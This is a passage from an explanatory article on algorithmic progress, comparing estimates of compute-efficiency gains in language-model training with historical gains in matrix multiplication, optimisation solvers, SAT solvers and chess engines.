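This is about 2.367 for c = 10 and 2.261 for c = 100, and it approaches 2.25 only as c grows without limit. Getting close to the formula's value for each c also takes a recipe with many variables and many rounds.

Suppose the method had a large constant and took a million times n^2.25 steps. It would beat the standard n³ method only when n^0.75 exceeded a million, which means matrices with more than 100 million rows. At eight bytes per number, one such matrix would fill more than 80 petabytes. The algorithms that held the record between 1990 and 2021 were no more practical, and as far as Sherry and Thompson knew, nobody had ever implemented them.

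The November proof also sets a limit on practical algorithms. As Maier explains, it shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2, even if additions aren't counted. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the standard method, so no algorithm for general matrices of that size can reduce the number of multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000. Strassen's method reduces it by a factor of about 6. A practical algorithm could still do much better, but nobody knows how much of the remaining gap it could close.

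## Training large language models

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and the efficiency gains researchers have measured come from needing fewer multiplications rather than from faster ways of doing each one. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, which has usually taken most of the compute, the developer runs the network over a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. This takes about 6 × N × D FLOP for N parameters and D tokens, so training a model with 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 7×10^18 FLOP. In post-training, the developer then trains the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers.

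Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. They measure finished models with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions or tasks. A method can save a lot of compute by one measure and little by the other.

Since rerunning old methods at today's scale would be expensive, most estimates rely on already released models. They require each model's score, release date and training compute, but developers often keep the compute secret.

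### Two ways to estimate progress

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a score and track the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× a year.

The estimated rate of progress can depend heavily on the target score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied the method to several levels of accuracy in image recognition. The compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, or 2.9× a year. For 84 per cent it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88 per cent every 0.67 months, which would be about 250,000× a year. Since 88 per cent was close to the best accuracy anyone had achieved, the last estimate presumably rests on a few models released close together.

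The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets out their equation for the loss L:

L = E + A / (q_N × N)^α + B / (q_D × D)^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model gets more parameters (N) and more training text (D), at rates set by α and β. q_N and q_D measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data. Ho and colleagues assumed that both grow exponentially with the calendar year.

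Ho and colleagues then compared the effect of a year with the effect of scale. If models released a year later do as well as older ones trained on three times the data, data efficiency has tripled. Combining both terms, they found that the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 each year. A later recalculation with updated data gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64 for that factor.

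### Estimates since 2025

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It then assumes that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where b reflects the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, it uses families of models that share the same methods but differ in compute. Only three families, with 12 models in all, had enough data: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

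The weakest part of the estimate is k, which gives 4× a year when estimated from the Llama 2 family alone and 20× when estimated from Llama 3.1 alone. On the same scale, the capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, so roughly half of the improvement came from algorithms and data and the rest from extra compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a different measure of capability, the time horizon developed by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that an AI agent completes half the time. With rounded figures, the calculation goes like this:

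1. The time horizon doubled every seven months, so it grew about 3.3× a year.
2. Within a family of models, multiplying compute by F multiplied the horizon by about F^0.45.
3. Effective compute must therefore have grown by 3.3^(1/0.45), or about 14× a year.
4. Physical training compute grew about 4× a year, which leaves 3.5× for algorithms.

The paper's own estimate is also 3.5×, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2× to 37×. The estimate is sensitive to the exponent, which comes from only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. An exponent of 0.40 would raise the estimate to about 5×.

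The highest estimate is for catch-up progress. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) again traced the least compute used to reach a given score, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, Scher fitted a line through every model that had reached the level with less compute than any before it. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with more data was about 60×.

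Individual slopes ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest was for a score that Grok 3 reached first, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with a tenth of the compute, by rough estimates. The slope was so steep because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for its score, not because training became ten times more efficient that week.

A critic in the comments argued that such models drove the whole result. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average was 44× and the median was still 16×, so the median seems the better summary. Scher and the critic also disagreed less than it appeared. For one score level, Scher predicted that the compute needed would fall 20-fold over the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted 13-fold.

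*The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models rather than training them. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year, or about 3× a year after correcting for competition and cheaper hardware. Prices per token fell much faster, by 82× a year in Scher's weighted average, but newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the first author of both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence in February 2026. Ho's best guess was about 10× a year for all training, including post-training, but Ho said the number could change from one day to the next.

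| Estimate | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model of pretraining loss | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | Statistical model of combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model of time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Scher (2025) | Least compute for a fixed score | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200×, around a judgement of 20× |
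| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Price of running open models, corrected for hardware | 3× | 5–10× before corrections |
| Anson Ho (2026) | Judgement from all the evidence | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges in the first and third rows are 95 per cent intervals, the Rosetta Stone range covers the intervals for its three Llama families, and the ranges for the two judgements are 80 per cent intervals.

The estimates all show fast progress, but they are not independent because they share many of the same models and compute estimates. A simpler approach is to compare GPT-3 (2020) with gpt-oss-20b (2025). Both were trained with about the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho uses that gap to estimate algorithmic progress at 2× to 5× a year.

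### Why the estimates disagree

The statistical model from 2024 treats all developers in a given year as equally good, which is clearly wrong. Whitfill shows how this can distort the result. If the developers with the best methods use less data because they are already ahead, models trained on little data will look surprisingly good, and the fit will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate progress over time. If the best developers also have the most data, the fit will attribute some of the gains from their methods to data and underestimate progress.

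Experiments that hold the method fixed put β, the effect of extra data, at about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. Since the fit divides the effect of a year by β, it could overstate the logarithmic growth rate ninefold, in which case the true rate would be about 1.13× a year rather than 3×. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the experiments and the fit differ in many other ways. In simulations with a true growth rate of 45 per cent a year, the estimate was 16.5 per cent or 93 per cent, depending on the direction of the bias.

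Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another source of disagreement. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction, but only because it excludes the compute used to train BERT.

Whether to count distillation as progress depends on the question. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. That reduction is catch-up progress, and it matters most for compute thresholds. Distillation does much less to extend the training frontier, because someone has to train the larger model first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate, while Scher includes them because future developers will also be able to learn from existing models. Both choices are reasonable, but excluding distilled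 models is hard because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

Developers can also tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at other work, and test questions can leak into the training text. Both make recent models look better than they are. Ho thinks estimates should be only slightly lower as a result, because models carry over much of what they learn to new tasks. Scher's index has a related bias because many of its tasks require the model to use software tools, and few developers trained models for such tasks in 2023.

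Post-training can bias the estimates in either direction. Estimates based only on pretraining loss leave out the gains from teaching models to reason, which one Epoch AI study put at roughly 10× on some benchmarks. But estimates that use the scores of finished models and count only their pretraining compute understate the compute used to train newer models, and so overstate progress. Scher assumes that post-training added less than 10 per cent to the compute of most models in the sample, but it added much more for some, such as Grok 4.

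Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to use. Scher checked the results against two Qwen models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the training compute needed falls roughly 40× a year. But it used so many tokens reasoning before it answered that it cost more to run than the older model.

### How much comes from better data

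If training efficiency improved 10× a year, it would have risen about a million-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. The two networks don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of it comes from better training text. Early developers used largely unfiltered web pages, while later ones filter the pages, generate text with other models and pay experts to write examples.

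Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with a version of the crossed experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public text collection, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Because losses on different collections are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

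At 10^19 FLOP, using the newest data was equivalent to having 12 times the compute, and using the newest recipe was equivalent to having 3.7 times. Multiplying these gives a gain of 44 times, but using both gave only about 15 times over the six years, or 1.57× a year. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores, but the compute gains clearly overlap. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, data accounts for 92 per cent of the progress on a log scale when it is changed first and 52 per cent when the recipe is changed first. Data therefore contributes more than the recipe in either order, but how much more is uncertain.

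These results may not hold for large models. A small network has little capacity, so unhelpful text does more harm. A large one needs so much text that strict filtering forces the developer to repeat the same pages. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became counterproductive as compute grew. Patel and Han also didn't test text generated by AI models or written by experts, which could make data more important than their experiment suggests. They point out that changes to the network often make larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. A measure of compute saved at small scale doesn't include this benefit.

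### Why some gains grow with compute

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small models. They began with ablations, in which a researcher removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how much more compute it then needs.

Most individual changes made little difference. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer way of encoding each token's position gave a gain of 1.44×, a newer activation function (the simple formula each unit applies to its input) gave 1.17×, and the choice of schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training gave less than 1.05×. The largest gains were 1.87× from rearranging the steps that keep the network's internal values in range, and 1.67× from a better optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters.

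Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a gain of 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×. Testing changes one at a time exaggerates their importance, because parts designed to work together do badly when only one is replaced. For changes they didn't test, published estimates are about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9× gives about 76×, far below the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

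Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. After subtracting the unavoidable loss, they found that the remaining loss of each type fell as a power of compute. Write this for the old and new methods as

old: L = a × C^(−α)

new: L = b × C^(−β), with β greater than α.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, these are two straight lines, and the new method's line is steeper. To find the compute-equivalent gain at compute C, find the compute C′ at which the old method would match the new one:

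a × C′^(−α) = b × C^(−β)

C′ = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

gain = C′/C = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

If the two slopes are equal, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new line is steeper, the exponent is positive and the gain grows with compute indefinitely.

The measured slopes were 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, which gives an exponent of 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 2.4 times larger. Lowering the transformer's remaining loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times the compute, so the gain should grow by a factor of 27^0.39, or 3.6. Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9× and 29× at those two loss levels, which differ by a factor of 3.7.

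Improvements to transformers since 2017 barely changed the slope, which was 0.089 for an older-style transformer. Changing the optimiser also had little effect. But the researchers identified one other gain that depends on scale, which comes from dividing compute better between parameters and text. Guidance from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 favoured large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase parameters and text at about the same rate. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the gain from switching to the newer advice is about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4× at 10^22 and 18× at 10^24.

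Extending the curves to a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023, which they put at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360× over LSTMs:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better division between parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else included, mainly mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |

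The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed progress. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, the total improvement would be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

The 22,000× estimate from Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times the reconstruction's total. The two are closer as yearly rates, at about 2.5× and 2.1× respectively over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. The reconstruction leaves out improvements in data, which could explain much of the difference.

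If this account is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions came from using more compute with a few old ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute T times either algorithmic quality A or T, whichever is smaller. Analysts usually assume that capability equals A times T, so they estimate A by dividing capability by T. With A at 1,000 and T at 100, capability is 10,000 and their estimate of A is 100. If T doubles, capability rises to 40,000 and the estimate doubles to 200, even though A is still 1,000. If T stays at 100, no invention can raise capability above 10,000.

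The real world is less extreme. Anson Ho points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A later section covers what a dependence on compute would mean for automated research.

### How far the curves can stretch

The largest models in these experiments used between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is four to five orders of magnitude beyond them. An earlier version of the paper extended the curves to about 10^23 FLOP and gave a total of more than 20,000×, close to the estimate from Ho and colleagues. The two estimates no longer agreed after the authors revised their measurements and budget.

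The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further than the transformer curve. The gain depends on how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, which is around 10^25 FLOP. The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10^17 FLOP. Nobody knows whether LSTMs would keep following the same trend over another eight orders of magnitude, or whether anyone could train one that large.

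The result is also sensitive to small errors in the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP the same, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress, so that conclusion is more reliable than the figure of 3,360×.

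The slopes depend on the setup. Another group found slopes between 0.092 and 0.106 for transformers with the same tokenizer and slightly different text, while the Chinchilla researchers found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different text. The LSTM slope is less certain because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well but published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM line steeper and reduce the gain. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, far shorter than the texts that current models handle.

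The reconstruction's estimate could also be too low. It counts mixture of experts as a fixed gain of 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other estimates 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The reconstruction also assumes that developers followed the 2020 guidance until 2022, but for many models there is no record of what they did.

Nobody has published a comparable curve for post-training. Forethought thinks training models to reason probably works better at larger scale. The usual method rewards the model for correct answers, so a model that almost never finds one has little to learn from. Forethought's view is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

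### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, offers a way to measure progress without extrapolating from a curve. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The training text stays the same, and the model can use up to about 124 million parameters per token, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2 uses. Every record comes with its code and training curve.

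Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record in the contest and found that the compute needed had fallen by a factor of almost 30. Contestants made these gains after 2024, but Gundlach spreads them over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 because the contest started from a recipe similar to GPT-2's. That gives an average reduction in compute of 1.6× a year.

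Nearly all of the time saved came from needing fewer operations. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. But the starting program was already highly optimised, so this is weak evidence of how much such work contributed before 2024.

The rate is almost identical to the 1.58× a year that an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues implies for models of about 10^18 FLOP. But much of the 1.58× comes from the switch to transformers, which happened before 2019, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, their experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun implies 6.8×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only at one size or only in this contest, but also that the experiments missed some real improvements.

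So far, the speedrun gains don't seem to grow with scale. They look similar, or if anything slightly smaller, in a contest for models with about 350 million parameters. This fits the finding that most improvements since 2017 left the slope unchanged.

Allowing for better data would raise the speedrun's total from about 30× to 300×, or 2.2× a year. The extra factor of ten comes from a 2024 project in which the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on one benchmark using under 10 billion tokens, compared with roughly 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI had probably trained on its much smaller collection of text about ten times over, which is inefficient. Gundlach estimates that better text alone accounted for 2× to 4×, and that the rest came from having more text and using it properly.

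### Byrnes's case for slower progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the most sceptical estimate. Byrnes argues that improvements to the core learning method, beyond a transformer trained with well-chosen settings, have raised compute efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. This counts mixture of experts and smaller changes to the network, but not better data, post-training or a better division of compute between parameters and text. The estimate relies heavily on the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence for their results.

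Byrnes mainly disputes a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. Over seven years, that rate would give a 16,000× gain. Amodei may have meant only the current rate, but Byrnes thinks even a total of 3,000× would be too high. He suspects that developers count some progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, has trouble connecting them and drops to 40 per cent, and then its engineers get back to 60 per cent. Inside the company, that last step looks like a 1.5× gain from software. But an outsider who multiplies it by the growth in the company's compute will get too large a total, because the company only returned to its earlier efficiency. Such gains are also limited, because no company can use more than 100 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed.

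Byrnes proposes a different explanation for the falling price of using AI. As the best models improve, developers distil them into better small models, which reach scores that used to require large models. Prices can therefore fall about 3× a year without methods for training from scratch improving at a similar rate. This is plausible, but Byrnes has no data on how much distillation the companies do.

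As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, another of Karpathy's projects, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes attributes 6× of this to cheaper hardware, 5× to better learning methods, 2.5× to better use of the chips and 8× to better data. These factors are guesses, chosen so that they multiply to 600, so they show only that slow progress in learning methods is compatible with a steep fall in cost. The 2.5× has some independent support from Gundlach, who compared GPT-2's cost with that of Karpathy's 2024 version. After allowing for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, Gundlach attributed the remaining fall of a little over 2× to better use of the chips. The prices and the number of passes through the text are so uncertain that the true figure could be anywhere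 from almost nothing to several times as much.

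## What the cases share and where AI training differs

The table compares the main cases. "Held fixed" is what stayed the same while the algorithms changed.

| Case | Period | Held fixed | Hardware | Algorithms | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One production-planning model | 1988–2003 | Machine | 1,000× | 43,000× | Weak: a single model and an assumed hardware factor |
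| Linear programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Machine | 20× | 9× | Good, though benchmarks favour hard problems |
| Mixed-integer programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Machine | 20× | 50× | Good, but only for problems the old solvers could finish |
| SAT, Fichte and colleagues (corrected version) | About 1999–2019 | Problems and time limit | From 41 to 91 problems solved | From 41 to 92 problems solved | Good: all four combinations tested, but no speedups |
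| Chess, Crafty | 1995–2010 | Machine | 1,000× | 23× | Weak: rough conversion from ratings |
| Chess, Stockfish 3 and 13 | 2013–2021 | Playing strength | 8× | 32× | Fair: direct matches, but very short games |
| Textbook algorithms, Sherry and Thompson | Varies | Problem size (a million items) | At least as fast as algorithms in 70% of families | 15% a year (median) | Broad, but covers only worst-case guarantees |
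| Image recognition, Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Accuracy | 11× | 44× | Fair: one task and an assumed hardware factor |
| Language models | Estimates up to 2026 | Loss or benchmark score | 5× a year, including higher spending | 2–6× a year | Weak: mostly statistical fits to very different models |

The SAT row gives the average number of problems each solver finished, out of 200, before and after changing only the machine or only the solvers. These averages come from the corrected experiment, not the faulty 2020 counts. The 11× for image recognition is the gain Moore's law would give over seven years. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes that figure from OpenAI's summary of the study.

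### Patterns across the cases

In most rows the algorithmic and hardware factors are similar on a logarithmic scale. Where both are speedups, the algorithms' share on that scale runs from 31 per cent for Crafty to 63 per cent for Stockfish. The similarity is loose, since the algorithmic factor in the planning model is 43 times the hardware factor, while for Crafty the hardware factor is larger.

Similar splits appear elsewhere. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) credits better algorithms with about 45 per cent of the progress in image recognition. *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, a post by one of the same paper's two researchers, finds that growth in output per worker in China and India often divides about evenly between more capital and better use of it. Thompson and colleagues report a wider range, with computing power explaining 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in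 chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. However, such regressions probably credit compute with some algorithmic gains.

Improved algorithms also tend to bring larger speedups on harder or larger problems. Koch and colleagues cite a comparison of the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX on 758 mixed-integer problems. The average speedup was about 12, but it was 528 on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Some of that difference is luck, because choosing the slowest old runs also selects problems on which the old solver happened to be unusually slow. Reordering a problem's rows and columns can change the running time substantially, and in tests by Koch and colleagues, the old solvers' running times varied about twice as much as the new ones' on a single core.

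In AI training, the counterpart of problem size is the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with compute. Ho and colleagues had looked for such an effect in their historical data and found it negligible. When they assumed that all progress came from steeper scaling, their model predicted held-out results about as poorly as models that assumed no progress. The experiments deserve more weight on this point, because historical data mix the effect of a method with the skill and budget of the developers who used it.

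*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes in its main estimate that a better method adds the same capability at every scale, by raising b in the formula capability = k × ln(compute) + b. If better methods raised k instead of b, their gains would grow with scale. A 5 per cent increase in k would have the same effect as using 10 times the compute at 10^20 FLOP and about 18 times at 10^25 FLOP.

Gains from hardware and algorithms often depend on each other. In the corrected SAT experiment, changing only the machine or only the solvers raised the average number of problems solved by about 50, but changing both raised it by 145. Part of the gain beyond the sum of the two separate gains may reflect the mix of difficulty among the 200 problems. Neural evaluation in chess and first-order methods for linear programs are clearer examples, since both would have achieved much less without suitable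 chips. The dependence can weaken, as it did for mixed-integer solvers once new chips mainly offered more cores.

### Why the two rates might match

If hardware and algorithms improved independently, nothing would keep their rates close. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* considers three sources of algorithmic progress: insights that people can use at once, insights that work only on fast enough machines, and discoveries that require experiments using a lot of computation. Citing a 2013 essay by the economist Robin Hanson, it argues that either of the last two would explain why the rates are close, because hardware would then drive algorithmic progress too. These explanations imply different outcomes if hardware stalled.

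Insights that need no special hardware would keep coming at the same rate. Some such insights clearly exist. Gomory's cuts were nearly forty years old when they helped to speed up CPLEX. In the corrected SAT experiment, the new solvers solved an average of 92 problems on the 1999 machine, compared with 41 for the old ones. Koch and colleagues wrote that hardware speedups had "gone mostly stale" while the solvers were "still going strong". But researchers may have needed a newer machine to discover a method that runs well on an old one.

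If ideas have to wait for faster machines, a hardware stall would slow algorithmic progress once developers had used up the ideas that suit existing chips. Linear programming fits this explanation best. Slides from Gurobi (2017) reported little progress in linear programming algorithms since 2004, although ordinary processors had become faster. Large gains returned when developers adapted first-order methods to GPUs, so the field seems to have needed a different kind of chip more than a faster ordinary processor. The need for faster machines can't explain the SAT solvers' gains on the 1999 machine.

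If discoveries come from experiments, the computing power available to researchers matters more than the speed of a user's machine. Progress would slow when researchers could no longer run more or larger experiments, but if chips stopped getting faster, they could buy more of them. Stockfish's history is consistent with this, since its software improved quickly even as desktop processors improved more slowly, and its developers came to test ideas on tens of thousands of cores.

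AI developers also experiment on a large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, leaving 90 per cent for experiments and other training. Yet many ideas need far less compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the resources used to develop a catalogue of innovations. Half would have been possible even if no project could use more compute than GPT-2's training did, or more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among innovations that used significant resources, requirements doubled every year, and counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new architecture.

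Faster hardware does not guarantee better algorithms. Sherry and Thompson found that improvements to textbook algorithms became less common after the 1970s, while processors were still getting much faster. They suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limits, or that researchers had already found the easy improvements. A common cause, such as more researchers or a growing economy, could drive progress in both hardware and algorithms, but many other technologies share those causes and have not improved nearly as fast.

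*Efficiency and resource use scaling parity* proposes another explanation, based on how people divide a budget. Performance is the product of several factors, such as the amount of compute and the efficiency of its use. Each factor F grows at the rate

growth rate of F = θ × I^λ / F^β,

where I is the investment in that factor and θ is a constant. A higher λ means that extra investment speeds up progress more, and a higher β means that further progress gets harder more quickly. If the total budget grows steadily at rate g and people divide it to get the fastest overall progress, each factor ends up growing at g × λ/β. Compute and efficiency therefore improve at similar rates if they have similar values of λ/β. The post acknowledges that there is no good reason to expect this in advance, so the model moves the coincidence to a different place without removing it.

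The budget model suits AI better than it suits solvers. An AI developer can choose between buying chips and paying for research, but a solver company has little influence on how fast the world's processors improve. In this model, a hardware stall wouldn't slow algorithmic progress, because hardware and algorithms each depend only on the investment made in them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a similar equation but treats experimental compute as part of the investment in algorithms. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which implies that λ/β is about 1. If half of the research budget went to experimental compute, and that compute stopped growing while the other inputs kept tripling, efficiency growth would eventually fall from 3× to about 1.7× a year. The fall would be larger if the other inputs were of little use without more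 experiments.

### The choice of fields

A sceptic could argue that the match only reflects which fields were chosen. In a summary of their survey, Sherry and Thompson write that claims about algorithmic progress have often relied on "inadequate data or narrowly focused problems". Their own results range from almost no improvement to enormous gains, so they show no such match.

The studied fields could show a match because of how they were selected, even if none existed overall. People have little reason to study fields where algorithms barely improve, and they stop benchmarking problems that enormous improvements have made trivial. The fields that remain have decades of records and steady progress in both hardware and algorithms. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* made a related objection to the chess case, arguing that a long history implies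 unusually slow progress. Who keeps the records can also matter. Hernandez and Brown note that the head of a solver company designed and ran the best-known solver benchmark, and had an incentive to show large gains.

This reply seems strong enough to show that an even split is not a law. It also weakens the argument that compute must drive algorithmic progress because the two improve at matching rates, an argument Epoch AI itself recommends accepting only tentatively. It does much less to weaken the finding that the two depend on each other, because researchers observed that dependence within individual fields.

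### How far the analogy with AI holds

Researchers can run an old solver and a new one on the same problem decades later because the task stays the same. A mixed-integer program from 1991 has the same best value today, and a proposed solution to a SAT formula is easy to check. AI researchers, by contrast, have to replace benchmarks as models master them, and no benchmark covers everything a model can do. In its article, Epoch AI warns that efficiency gains on a narrow task overstate general progress, because some of the methods help only with that task.

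AI studies also tend to start measuring later in a capability's history than solver studies do. Bixby's solver tests included problems that early versions couldn't finish, while Hernandez and Brown began only after AlexNet had shown that its accuracy was possible. Their efficiency figure therefore leaves out the step from impossible to possible, which Koch and colleagues consider the most impressive part of solver progress. The advice to report speedups separately from newly solved problems still applies to AI, where it would mean measuring the fall in compute for a fixed capability separately from the appearance of new capabilities.

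New ideas are also harder to test in AI. A solver developer can run a new method on one machine and see roughly the gain that customers will get. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a training method whose benefit depends on scale may look modest in a small run, and that a method could even make a small model worse but a large one better. Limits on compute could therefore stop researchers from discovering improvements as well as using them. Forethought adds that larger runs make good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, a gain that researchers would easily notice.

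DeepSeek-V3 shows why it is hard to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful H100s. Better methods clearly made up for much of the difference in compute. But the most important of them work best at scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a very large run. Hardware and algorithms therefore depend on each other in AI as they do in solvers, probably more strongly. The solvers' steady progress without much better hardware is a less reliable guide to progress in AI.

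AI progress may also come from fewer changes than solver progress does. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes solver progress to decades of incremental improvements rather than to any single technique. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed language-model progress and attributed 88 per cent of it to two changes. If they are right, a smooth past trend is weaker evidence about the next few years in AI than in solvers, because AI progress depends heavily on when the next large change comes.

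The largest difference is spending. Koch and colleagues' hardware factor of 20 over about twenty years equals 16 per cent a year and comes from replacing one desktop processor with another. AI developers increase training compute about fivefold a year, mostly by buying more chips and running them for longer. Better models also bring in revenue that helps pay for this. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although outside investment still finances most of their spending.

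The apparent match between algorithms and compute in AI therefore differs from the match in solvers. With algorithms improving 2× to 6× a year and compute growing 5×, algorithms account for 30 to 53 per cent of the combined gain on a log scale, much as in the older fields. If we count only the compute gain from better chips, which Genewein and colleagues assume is 1.5× a year, the algorithms' share rises to 63 to 82 per cent. The solver studies compare single machines, so they can't show what happens to algorithmic progress when chips keep improving but spending stops growing.

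## Whether AI progress could come to depend more on algorithms than on compute

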